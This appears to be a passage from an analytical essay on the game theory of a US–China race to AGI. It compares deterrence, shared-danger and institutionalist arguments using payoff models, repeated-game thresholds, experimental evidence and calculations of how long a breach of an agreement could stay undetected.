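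A threat also needs a red line, an act that both sides can recognise as triggering a response. A missile launch is such an act. Progress in AI comes in many steps, and if Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right that no single step confers dominance, there is no obvious place to draw the line. Governments can estimate the size of a data centre from satellite images, but, as the LessWrong essay points out, they cannot see from outside what algorithms it runs. A red line based on size would be easier to monitor, but it would also catch ordinary commercial projects. Basing it on capability would fit the danger better, but a rival might cross the line unnoticed or be wrongly accused of crossing it.

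If a state waits for proof of cheating, it may act too late, but if it acts on suspicion, it attacks a nuclear-armed rival that may have been keeping to the rules. The rival cannot easily prove that it has complied, because states have reasons to lie about their capabilities and each knows this about the other. More openness would help, though according to the LessWrong essay, a government might be more frightened by what it learned.

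Even if governments could agree on the line, the threat might not last. Nuclear deterrence works because a country can still retaliate after a first strike. *Why AGI is not like climate change* points out that a country could not retaliate once a rival had reached controllable superintelligence. It has to act before the rival succeeds, and its chance to do so shrinks if the rival protects its facilities better or learns to do the same work with fewer chips. A country trying to keep its lead would want to do both anyway. MAIM requires each side to leave its most valuable projects open to attack, and a government that expects others to defect will be reluctant to do that for long.

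## The view that shared danger makes restraint self-interested

Some writers think governments can have good reason to hold back even if nobody threatens to sabotage them. If a superintelligence escaped human control, the country that built it would suffer along with its rivals, so a government that raced against a restrained rival would endanger itself. In the RAND model, this is the case where the shared loss, c, exceeds the expected gain from accelerating alone, which makes the game a stag hunt. These writers argue that c is large and that the usual reasons for racing imply this.

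### The prize and the danger

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant their opponents' premises that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They take no position on how likely anyone is to lose control of such a system. They argue that a government that accepts these premises must also acknowledge three dangers.

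One danger is war, since a nuclear power that feared being disarmed might attack the superintelligence project first, hoping to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without this risk. The first is that rivals have not realised what superintelligence means, but then they are not racing and there is no need to beat them. The second is that the project stays secret, which is unlikely given its size. The third is that rivals expect to win, but then the race is close and nobody can spare time for safety.

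Another danger is that researchers lose control of the AI. A lead is decisive only if it grows faster than others can copy, steal or attack the technology, so the premise of a decisive lead implies very rapid progress, probably from AI that improves AI. Researchers would then have the least time to adapt their methods of control, and the system they might lose control of could overwhelm any army.

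The last danger is that the few people who controlled a superintelligence would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier. This is a good reason for Americans not to race in the name of democracy, but a weaker basis for predicting what governments will do. A leader who expected to hold that power might welcome it, and an authoritarian government has fewer checks and balances to lose.

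Katzke and Futerman conclude that the game is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They assign payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint alone. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11 per cent likely to do the same. They infer that even far from perfect inspection could be good enough. But they chose the payoffs to illustrate the game and did not estimate them.

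One of their own examples shows how a state could accept the danger and race anyway. Suppose Washington sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control, it will build, because 10 is less than 20. The example treats China's decision as fixed, but if an agreement cut the chance of China building one to below 10 per cent, a government with the same fears would prefer to stop.

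### Which assumption changes the game

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also end with a stag hunt, but the greater danger of mutual racing alone leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma. They then change two more payoffs, one at a time.

| What they assume | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racing view | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Mutual racing is more dangerous | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
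| The winner may not dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Borderline |
| Cooperation has benefits of its own | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Stag hunt |

If it is doubtful that the winner of a race could dominate, the game is on the border of the prisoner's dilemma, because a country whose rival holds back does equally well by racing or holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. But racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if there is any chance that the rival will race.

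Only the last change produces a stag hunt. It reflects their view that countries working together can reduce the dangers of AI, and perhaps the risk of war. But the payoff of 5 is for active cooperation, whereas the earlier 3 was for not racing. A government deciding whether to hold back cannot count on the benefits of an agreement it does not yet have.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could have reached a stag hunt without this step. They lower the payoff for mutual racing because haste is dangerous, but a country that races alone also takes risks, though perhaps smaller ones. Lowering the payoff for racing alone from 3 to 2 for that reason would be enough to make restraint the best reply to restraint. Either way, mutual racing remains an equilibrium. With their final numbers, a country should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than one-third likely to do so, compared with one-ninth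 in Katzke and Futerman's example. They warn against reading much into the numbers beyond their order.

### How bad a catastrophe would have to be

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how costly a catastrophe must be before countries prefer to pause. Dung is one of the seven authors, so the paper's agreement with his earlier work is not independent support for it. In the model, a leader and a laggard choose once between racing and pausing. The result depends on four quantities:

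- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's head start, which reflects its computing power, research and wealth.
- The winner's advantage, W, ranges from 0, when losing the race costs nothing, to 1, when the winner takes everything.
- The cost of lost control, C, is how bad a catastrophe would be for both countries, in units where a safe win is worth 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how far chance decides who wins.

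A country receives 1 if it wins safely, 1 − W if its rival wins safely, and −C if the winner's system escapes control. A winner that paused poses no risk of catastrophe, while one that raced poses a 15 per cent risk. Roussel and colleagues assumed this figure after looking at expert surveys. It is higher than the figure of about 5 per cent that experts typically give for human extinction because it also covers disasters such as a permanent loss of control.

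Let q be the rival's chance of winning when both countries choose the same policy. It equals 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)) if the rival is the leader, and 1 minus that if the rival is the laggard. Let B = 0.15/σ, which measures how much speed a country gains by racing while the other pauses. A country whose rival pauses will pause too if

C ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − e^(−B))q − 1.

A country whose rival races will still pause if

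C ≥ (0.85W/0.15)(e^B − 1)q − 1.

The table applies these formulas with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. Its first column gives the leader's chance of winning when both choose the same policy, and the other columns give the values of C that lead to each outcome.

| Leader's chance | Both race | Trust problem: both race or both pause | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (equal rivals) | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
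| 73% | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |
| 95% | Never | Never | Below 3.9 | Above 3.9 |

Because W is 1, a country that loses safely receives 0. A C of 1.6 therefore means that catastrophe is 1.6 times as far below defeat as victory is above it. A government that considers extinction ten times as bad on this scale would pause even against an equal rival that was racing. One that considers defeat as bad as extinction has a C of 0 and would race against any rival close to it. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, warned that officials might reason this way, like those who said "Better dead than Red" in the Cold War. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), quotes the warning in its own case against racing.

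Roussel and colleagues say that the temptation to cut corners is greatest when the two countries are nearly level. The table supports this in one respect. Equal rivals may both race even when C is as high as 8.9, but if the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning, they both race only when C is below 1.4. However, a small lead widens the range in which mutual racing is the only outcome, from values of C up to 1.6 when the rivals are equal to values up to 2.8 when the leader has a 73 per cent chance. The further the laggard falls behind, the more willing it is to race against a pausing leader, because it has less chance of winning by being careful.

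A smaller prize or a greater role for chance makes pausing easier. For equal rivals, reducing the prize, W, to 0.7 lowers the two thresholds from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the role of chance, σ, instead lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then has less effect on who wins. The thresholds also depend on the assumed risk. If racing carried a 5 per cent risk and gained correspondingly less speed, they would be 2.9 and 5.2.

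Unlike in the RAND model, a great enough danger can stop a country from racing even when its rival races. This is because only the winner's precautions matter, so both countries are safe if the one that pauses wins, and it still has some chance of winning. With equal rivals and σ = 0.1, that chance is 18 per cent.

This also means that what Roussel and colleagues call a moratorium is not quite one, because somebody still builds superintelligence, though safely, when both countries pause. When W is 1, the other country gets nothing. An agreement not to build superintelligence at all would leave both countries roughly where they are now, but the model assigns no value to that outcome. Similarly, σ is supposed to represent doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the formulas one country always wins.

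### Keeping pace with safety research

Countries could also keep developing AI, but no faster than they learn to make it safe. Dario Amodei called for this in September 2026 under the name "pacing the frontier", and the heads of several other American AI companies soon supported him. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two companies would limit their pace this way out of self-interest, without a government forcing them to.

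Each firm in their model chooses how fast to develop at every moment, from a complete pause (0) to full speed (1). Safety research raises the threshold of safe capability at a fixed speed, g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below this threshold. Once it goes above, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk may grow as the firm gets further above the threshold. Until a disaster happens, a firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability increases and falls at rate β as its rival's does, with α larger than β.

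The firms' behaviour depends on the effective hazard, a number that summarises how dangerous it is to race from the safety threshold onwards.

| Effective hazard | What the firms can do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Race, but not pace permanently |
| Between the two cutoffs | Either race or pace |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pace, but not race permanently |

Two firms that race together increase their profits at rate α − β, and pacing reduces that growth by a share 1 − g. They can sustain pacing only if the danger outweighs this loss. A firm that slows down alone gives up more, because it loses growth at rate α and its rival does not slow down in return. The danger must therefore be greater to make slowing down alone worthwhile.

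In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one-half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard, 0.9, lies between them. Two equal firms at the safety threshold would each get 0.40 from pacing and 0.345 from racing, measured against their current profits. But a firm slightly ahead of a rival that always races gets 0.345 if it races from the start, and only 0.340 if it slows down until the rival catches up and then resumes racing. This small difference is enough to keep both firms racing, even though neither wants to.

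Faster safety research can get the firms out of permanent racing. If the risk above the threshold is constant at 0.9, raising g from one-half to three-quarters halves both cutoffs, to 0.25 and 0.5, and permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. Starting early also matters, because when capability is already far above the threshold, waiting for safety research to catch up means giving up so much growth, and exposes the firms to danger for so long, that they prefer to keep racing. Greater danger makes restraint more attractive only while the firms can still get back to safety in a reasonable time.

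Fudenberg and Koh built the model for companies that maximise profit, and they suggest only that it might also apply to competition between the United States and China. The analogy leaves out the main reason states might race, because nobody in the model wins and a firm that falls behind loses profit but not its independence. But firms in the model also lose only profits in a disaster, whereas a government would presumably care about its citizens' lives too. Fudenberg and Koh note that counting wider losses would make pacing easier to sustain. They also find that pacing becomes harder when firms can hide their progress, a problem that governments share.

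### When the danger cancels out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by contrast, concludes that making the catastrophe worse deters nobody. It models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything and a catastrophe would harm everyone. The harm from a catastrophe is included in every player's payoff whether the player deploys its system or delays, so it cancels out when the player compares the two. A worse catastrophe even widens what the paper calls the "suicide region", the conditions under which rational players deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

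These models differ mainly in whether one side can reduce the danger by holding back. In the RAND model, a side cannot do so once its rival races, so the danger cancels out of its decision there too. In Roussel and colleagues' model it can, because a cautious country might win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on whichever firm is ahead, so the leader can reduce it by slowing down, at least until its rival catches up, but the follower cannot. A country with a clear lead in AI therefore has a better reason to slow down alone than one that is level or behind. The cancellation argument is much stronger for two equal rivals that both expect a race.

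Other models leave the harm from misaligned AI out of a government's goals. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a state's security depends on its AI capability relative to its rival's, much as in the argument about relative gains. A state that pauses while its rival races becomes less secure, so the two face a prisoner's dilemma in which both cut safety to the minimum. No danger from misalignment could be great enough to change this result, because the measure of security doesn't include it. The paper's reason for the omission is that defeat by a rival is an immediate risk while misalignment is a later one. That may well describe how some officials think, but a government that expected to lose control of its AI within a few years would have little reason to ignore that risk.

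### What governments believe

Shared danger restrains two governments only if both believe in it and each expects the other to act on that belief. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can each stop racing permanently at any time. Neither firm knows whether the other is rational or will never stop, and the danger is high enough that a rational firm would stop if the other did. If the firms have little trust in each other's rationality, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race until disaster strikes. With high trust, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. Two governments that both feared superintelligence could therefore still race if each thought the other was reckless.

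Much of the evidence on how people see the danger comes from surveys, including one of 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Rendall and colleagues report that 40 per cent of them saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. According to Roussel and colleagues, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of disasters on the scale of extinction or a permanent loss of control. The answers are already dated, because the researchers gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and many experts now expect that within a decade.

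The public is worried too. Roussel and colleagues cite three polls, though without their sample sizes:

| Poll | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov | April 2023 | 43% at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction |
| Reuters/Ipsos | May 2023 | 61% of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity |
| Future of Life Institute | October 2025 | 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable |

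Roussel and colleagues cite these polls, expert warnings and new government AI safety institutes as signs that the perceived harm of losing control is rising. The polls cannot show a rise because their questions differed. Two of the paper's authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

The surveys are even weaker evidence of what governments think. Polls of Americans do not measure the views of Chinese leaders, and American leaders may not share the public's fears. Someone who thinks AI might cause human extinction could also still prefer that risk to Chinese dominance. The reported answers do not show how people would weigh a catastrophe against defeat by a rival, which is the comparison that C represents.

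Governments' record is mixed. Rendall and colleagues find that the Trump administration has sought global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what its makers intended. Yet it has allowed Nvidia to sell some advanced chips to China, which is hard to reconcile with an all-out race. They see no clear sign that China is racing to superintelligence either, at least in public.

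They also think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now. Katzke and Futerman's argument depends on governments understanding both the prize and the danger, but governments could become convinced of the prize first. A country whose leaders are not racing because they doubt superintelligence is possible could start as soon as they change their minds, without ever having taken the danger seriously.

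## The view that repeated dealings and institutions can sustain cooperation

A government that would gain from defecting may still cooperate if it expects to deal with its rival again, because the rival could retaliate later. John Nash made this point about the first prisoner's dilemma experiment, and liberal institutionalists later built a theory of international relations on it. They think that even self-interested states can enforce agreements themselves by responding in kind, and that institutions make this easier. AI is a hard case for the theory, because the first state to build AGI might no longer have to fear retaliation.

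### Why repetition changes the game

Suppose two governments play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, measure how much a payoff in the next round counts compared with the same payoff now. It reflects both patience and the chance that there will be a next round. A perfectly patient government that sees a 10 per cent chance of dealings ending after each round has a δ of 0.9. Political scientists call the weight of later rounds the "shadow of the future".

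The harshest way to answer a breach is the grim trigger. A government using it cooperates until the other side defects once, and then defects for good. If both governments use it, each receives R in every round, which is worth

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

A government that defects receives T once and P in every later round, which is worth

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

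δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

In the RAND example with c = 1, T is 6.6, R is 6 and P is 5, so cooperation requires a δ of at least 0.6/1.6, or 0.375. A government that breaches the agreement gains 0.6 once and loses 1 in every later round. The calculation treats each round as a separate contest with its own payoffs, which an AGI race is not, but it shows that cooperation can require little concern for the future.

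The threat is credible in the sense that once both governments are defecting, neither gains by being the only one to stop. But carrying it out also lowers the injured government's payoff by 1 per round. If both sides expect to resume cooperating after a few rounds, a government that considers a breach has less to lose, so the threat deters less.

The argument also fails if both governments know which round will be the last. Suppose there will be exactly ten. In the tenth, neither has any future cooperation to lose, so both defect. Nothing they do in the ninth can change that, so they defect in the ninth as well, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. This reasoning, called backward induction, implies that a thousand rounds with a known end produce no more cooperation than one. As the political scientist Robert Axelrod (2000) explains, players who don't know when the game will end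 have both a reason and an opportunity to cooperate.

Even then, cooperation is only one possible outcome. According to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible average payoffs that give each of them more than it could secure alone. In the example, a government can secure 5 by always defecting, and many unequal arrangements would give both governments more than that. If one government accelerated alone in every fifth round and the other tolerated it, the first would average 6.12 and the second 5.48. Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium, and the theorem cannot be used to predict which outcome two governments will reach.

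### Tit for tat and the problem of mistakes

Around 1980, Axelrod ran two computer tournaments to find out which strategies do well in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. According to Dal Bó and Fréchette's *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016), fourteen game theorists submitted strategies for the first, which had a fixed number of rounds. The second attracted 62 entries, some from readers of journals for small-computer users. Its games had a 99.654 per cent chance of continuing after each round, which implies a median length of about 200 rounds.

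Tit for tat won both tournaments. A player using it cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Axelrod thought it succeeded because such a player never defects first, retaliates at once, forgives as soon as the other cooperates again, and is easy to understand.

Tit for tat won on total points without ever outscoring the player it faced, because a player who only copies the opponent's moves never defects more often than the opponent. The win therefore offers little reassurance to a government that wants to stay ahead of one particular rival. It also depended on the other entries, since a lone player using tit for tat would have finished last in a field of players who always defected.

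Governments cannot see each other's moves perfectly, whereas players in the tournaments could. Suppose two governments are using tit for tat and one mistakes a cooperative move for a breach. It defects in the next round, the other retaliates in the round after, and they keep taking turns to defect until another mistake either restores cooperation or starts a run of mutual defection. Over the long run, the pair spends equal time in all four combinations of moves, however rare mistakes are. With the payoffs for c = 1, each government averages 5.25, so they lose three-quarters of the gain from cooperating because of misperception. With the grim trigger, they lose all of that gain from the first mistake on.

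Jianzhong Wu and Axelrod tested two remedies in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995), and both worked well. One is generosity, which means letting some breaches go unpunished, and the other is contrition, which means accepting retaliation for one's own mistaken defection without hitting back. Contrition helps only if a government knows it made the mistake, so generosity protects better against misperception. In the same example, a very patient government could overlook five in eight breaches, chosen at random, before its rival would do as well by cheating constantly as by cooperating. But if one breach can decide the race, a government cannot safely overlook any.

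### What institutions can add

In *Achieving Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985), Axelrod and Robert Keohane argued that cooperation between states depends on how much their interests overlap, how much the future matters to them, and how many states take part. The overlap depends on the payoffs, and is greater in a prisoner's dilemma than in a deadlock. The future matters more when governments plan far ahead, learn quickly and reliably what others have done, and face similar stakes from one round to the next. A state might keep an agreement through ten minor tests but break it when a single round is worth more than all the others together.

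Cheating is harder to punish when more states are involved. States may not know who cheated, a punishment may also hurt those that complied, and each state would rather another did the punishing. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022), a survey of models of large groups, similarly emphasises what members know and which rewards and punishments they can use. If only the United States and China can build the most capable AI, the number of states is not the main obstacle, but it will matter more if the technology spreads.

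Keohane, in *After Hegemony* (1984), asked whether the advanced capitalist countries could keep cooperating once the United States no longer dominated the world economy as it had after the Second World War. He thought they could, with the help of international regimes, which are the rules, norms and procedures that states build around an issue such as trade or money. He saw regimes as a way to help self-interested states reach agreements and keep them, not as weak substitutes for a world government.

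Institutions can sustain cooperation partly by providing information. Keohane compared the problem to the used car market, where buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one offer so little that the owners of good cars won't sell. Similarly, a government that intends to keep its promises gains little from making them if nobody can tell it from one that doesn't. Regular reports, inspections and personal contact between officials make it easier to tell the two apart. In an earlier article, *The demand for international regimes* (1982), Keohane argued that governments whose decision-making is closed to outsiders have more trouble taking part in regimes than open ones do. That is a handicap for China, and it would be one for an American AGI project run in military secrecy.

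Regimes also make each new agreement easier to negotiate, because states don't have to settle procedures and definitions afresh. If an institution had already decided whether buying more AI chips counts as accelerating, one side would be less likely to retaliate against something the other thought was allowed.

Linking issues can also make cooperation easier to sustain. Suppose that a breach of the AI agreement would also end a trade arrangement worth 1 to each country in every round. With c = 1, the lowest δ that sustains cooperation would fall from 0.375 to 0.6/2.6, or about 0.23. But the country that carried out the threat would lose the trade too, so it would have to be willing to accept that loss to enforce the agreement.

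Keohane studied mostly economic cooperation, and most of the countries involved were allies. Axelrod and Keohane noted that in economic relations neither side can usually eliminate the other or transform the game in a single move, while in security affairs a surprise attack sometimes can. AGI would be like a surprise attack in this respect if it gave its owner a decisive military advantage.

### Whether AGI would end the game

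Abraham and colleagues address this problem in the repeated version of their model. In each round, AGI does not arrive with probability p, in which case both countries choose again. Otherwise it arrives, the game ends, and they receive the payoffs of the single-round model.

Suppose for now that neither country earns anything until AGI arrives. A country that breaks a grim-trigger agreement improves its odds only if AGI arrives in that same round, before its rival has responded. With the earlier numbers, its expected gain is (1 − p) × 1.6. It loses c, because at least one country races from the breach onwards, so AGI will arrive under dangerous conditions whenever it comes. With c = 1, cooperation holds if (1 − p) × 1.6 ≤ 1, which means p ≥ 0.375, the same threshold as in the ordinary repeated game with p in place of δ. So cooperation is possible even if AGI is certain to end the game some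 day, as long as another round is likely enough.

All of the deterrence here comes from c. If racing added no danger, a return to racing would not hurt the cheat, and cooperation would fail however likely another round was. The institutionalist case therefore still depends on shared danger, but on much less of it than a stag hunt requires. With p = 0.9, a c of 0.16 is enough to sustain cooperation, a tenth of the amount needed to turn the single round into a stag hunt. The size of the prize matters just as much. If finishing first were worth 100 instead of 10, the gain from accelerating alone would be 0.2 × 98 = 19.6, and with c = 1 cooperation would require a p of about 0.95.

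Countries also earn something before AGI arrives, by selling weaker systems or using them in government and war. Abraham and colleagues write C for each country's interim return in a round when both hold back, D when both accelerate, and F for a country that accelerates alone. The grim trigger then sustains cooperation if

c + (C − D) × p/(1 − p) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D).

The factor p/(1 − p) is the expected number of rounds before AGI arrives. The table keeps c = 1 and the earlier values of A, B and x, and uses made-up interim returns.

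| Interim returns | C | D | F | Values of p that sustain cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | Above 0.375 |
| Mutual restraint pays more than mutual racing | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Above 0.41 |
| Mutual racing pays more than mutual restraint | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | Between 0.46 and 0.88 |

A long wait works against cooperation when racing yields a higher payoff in the meantime. At p = 0.9, the countries expect nine more rounds, and in each, restraint yields 0.1 less than racing. Together, those losses nearly equal the danger that restraint avoids. Abraham and colleagues show that as p approaches 1, the outcome depends on whether C exceeds D. An agreement is therefore more likely to last if it benefits its members while they wait, perhaps through shared safety research or access to each other's markets.

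The model keeps p constant, though its makers acknowledge that AGI may become more likely as research advances. With no interim returns and c = 1, restraint stops being worthwhile in any round where p is below 0.375. If both governments know when p will fall below that level, they can foresee the agreement's collapse, and by backward induction neither has a reason to keep to it even in the first round. Uncertainty about how close AGI is may therefore help preserve an agreement.

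A more serious problem is that the model gives a cheat no lasting lead. If AGI does not arrive in the round of the breach, the two countries then race on equal terms, whereas a real cheat would keep some of its lead. If the cheat still had a 60 per cent chance of winning in every later round, the threshold for p would double to 0.75. If it kept its full 70 per cent chance, it could expect 6.6 from cheating and 6 from cooperating no matter when AGI arrived, and no value of p would deter it. So a country can deter a breach only if it could catch up afterwards, which depends partly on how soon it learns that it has fallen behind.

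### Hard bargaining and shallow agreements

Governments have to settle an agreement's terms before they can enforce it. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), Fearon argued that realists and institutionalists had both paid too little attention to bargaining over those terms. A long shadow of the future makes an agreement easier to enforce, but it also gives each side more reason to bargain hard, since they will live with the terms for longer. Governments may then delay in the hope of a better deal.

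The unequal arrangement from the repeated game shows how strong this effect can be. One government averages 6.12 and the other 5.48, while each would get 5 without an agreement. Suppose a government can accept the worse share now, or hold out for one round and hope that its rival gives in. If it holds out, it loses 0.48 in that round, but if its rival gives in, it gains 0.64 in every later round. When δ is 0.5, it should hold out only if it thinks its rival is at least 75 per cent likely to give in. When δ is 0.9, a chance of about 8 per cent is enough. Both governments can reason this way, so two patient states might leave a good agreement unsigned for years without either intending to cheat.

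An AGI race should shorten the bargaining if both governments fear that AGI could arrive while they talk, but not if one of them thinks it would gain by waiting. Institutions may also shorten it, because existing rules and precedents give negotiators obvious terms to agree on and a way to revise them later.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that states may comply with most treaties because those treaties require little more than they would have done anyway. They were responding to scholars who had observed that states comply with most treaties even though they rarely punish breaches, and had concluded that enforcement matters little. They measured the depth of an agreement by how far it moves states from what they would do without it. The deeper the agreement, the more a state can gain by breaking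 it, and the stronger the punishment must be to deter it. By this reasoning, an agreement requiring AI developers to publish safety policies they already publish could achieve perfect compliance and leave the race unchanged.

Shallow agreements can still be a useful start. They bring officials together and can set up the reporting and inspection that a deeper agreement would need. Downs and colleagues thought deep cooperation was possible if enforcement was strong enough to match. But a good record on easy obligations is weak evidence that states will keep hard ones. The more important test is whether obligations become more demanding and states still comply.

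### What people do in experiments

Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers on the prisoner's dilemma, with 2,415 participants and more than 157,000 choices. In most of the experiments, pairs played a game that had a known probability of continuing after each round. When the game ended, participants started another with a new partner. The two economists used these data to estimate how many people would cooperate in the first round of a game. The estimates here are for one set of payoffs.

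| Chance of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 89.5% | 62% | 69% | 81% |

People cooperate more when the future matters more, but the effect is small until they have had practice. Governments will have no practice at racing to AGI, so the first column is the more worrying comparison. They have long experience of arms control and trade talks, but it is hard to know how much of it would carry over.

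Satisfying the grim-trigger condition is not enough to make most people cooperate. In the seventh game, 49 per cent cooperated at the start when it was met, compared with 14 per cent when it was not. A likely reason is that the condition ignores the risk of cooperating with someone who defects. Dal Bó and Fréchette therefore also ask whether cooperation is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to use the grim trigger or always defect. For the c = 1 payoffs, this requires a δ of at least 0.69, compared with 0.375 for the grim-trigger condition. With these payoffs, a government with a δ of 0.5 should cooperate only if it is at least 80 per cent confident that its rival is using the grim trigger, whereas with a δ of 0.9 it needs to be only 16 per cent confident.

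In one of the experiments, cooperation could be an equilibrium once δ, the chance of another round, reached 0.40, but it passed this stricter test only above 0.61. An estimated 76 per cent of players always defected when the chance of another round was 50 per cent, compared with 11 per cent when it was 75 per cent. Across the experiments, most behaviour fitted one of three strategies, namely always defect, grim trigger or tit for tat.

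Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied a race more directly. Online participants played in pairs as companies developing a technology. In each round they chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. The player in front won a prize, but a winner who had chosen unsafe development could lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this loss rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

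Before collecting the data, the two researchers registered the hypotheses that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, and that their general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither hypothesis. After the opening round, participants chose unsafe development 56 per cent of the time at both risk levels. The researchers later added a condition with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, where the figure was 64 per cent.

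The main findings instead come from exploratory analyses of 2,888 choices by 338 participants. People were more likely to choose unsafe development if their rival had just done so. In one regression, the odds were more than twice as high after a rival's unsafe choice, but the association was not quite statistically significant in the preregistered type of analysis. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, the one behind was more likely to switch to unsafe development, but this was significant only in a regression that also included each player's opening choice. After a participant had played unsafe against a safe rival, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that these associations do not show what caused a choice.

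The game in the experiment is also not a prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, each player gets 2 if both play unsafe and 1 if both play safe, which makes the round a deadlock. Over the whole race, the risk of losing everything changes the totals. Two players who always play safe can expect 59 each. Two who always play unsafe can expect about 61 each when the maximum risk is 10 per cent, 27 when it is 60 per cent and 7 when it is 90 per cent. If players had to choose one policy for the whole race, the game would be a deadlock at 10 per cent and a stag hunt at 60 and 90 per cent. It would be a prisoner's dilemma only at maximum risks between about 13 and 52 per cent, which the experiment did not test.

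The participants were also individuals playing for a bonus of at most £5 in a session of about 20 minutes. Governments have advisers, intelligence agencies and long histories with one another, and domestic politics may make them more or less willing to cooperate. In the experiment, only a winner who had taken risks faced the danger, whereas an uncontrolled AGI would threaten both sides. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how the American or Chinese government would act. The tendency to copy a rival's last move is more likely to carry over, since it also appears in older prisoner's dilemma experiments. It would help governments punish a real breach, but it could also lead them to start a race over a false alarm.

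## Whether a breach can be detected and answered in time

Supporters of the three views disagree about whether governments fear a rival's victory more than an uncontrolled AI, how soon a breach of an agreement would be detected, whether a crisis would push states towards cooperation, and what states' conduct in cyberspace and on AI reveals. The speed of detection matters most to institutionalists, because a government can retaliate only against a breach it knows about. Realists doubt that a government would find out in time.

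The detection lag is the time between a breach and the other side discovering it. The response window is the time a state has to answer a breach before the breach becomes decisive. A threat to retaliate deters cheating only if the other side is likely enough to detect the breach and respond within that window.

### How long a breach can stay hidden

In the repeated version of the RAND model, each country learns what the other did before it chooses again. Abraham and colleagues did not examine breaches that stay hidden longer, but a short calculation can add them to the model. In the example with c = 1 and no earnings before AGI arrives, suppose one country secretly accelerates and its rival, which uses the grim trigger, finds out only after k rounds, counting the round of the breach.

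If p is again the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, it arrives during the hidden period with probability 1 − p^k. Only then does the cheat get its expected gain of 1.6, but it loses 1, the value of c, whenever AGI arrives. Cooperation therefore holds if

1.6(1 − p^k) ≤ 1,

which simplifies to p^k ≥ 0.375.

| Chance of AGI in each round | Longest a breach can stay hidden | The same, if the cheat keeps half its advantage |
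|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 rounds | 2 rounds |
| 20% | 4 rounds | 1 round |
| 50% | 1 round | No agreement holds |

The limits in the middle column are just below the average numbers of rounds before AGI arrives, which are ten, five and two. With these payoffs, two governments that expected AGI in about ten years could rely on inspections that took several years to uncover a breach. If they expected AGI within a year, they would have to uncover a breach within months.

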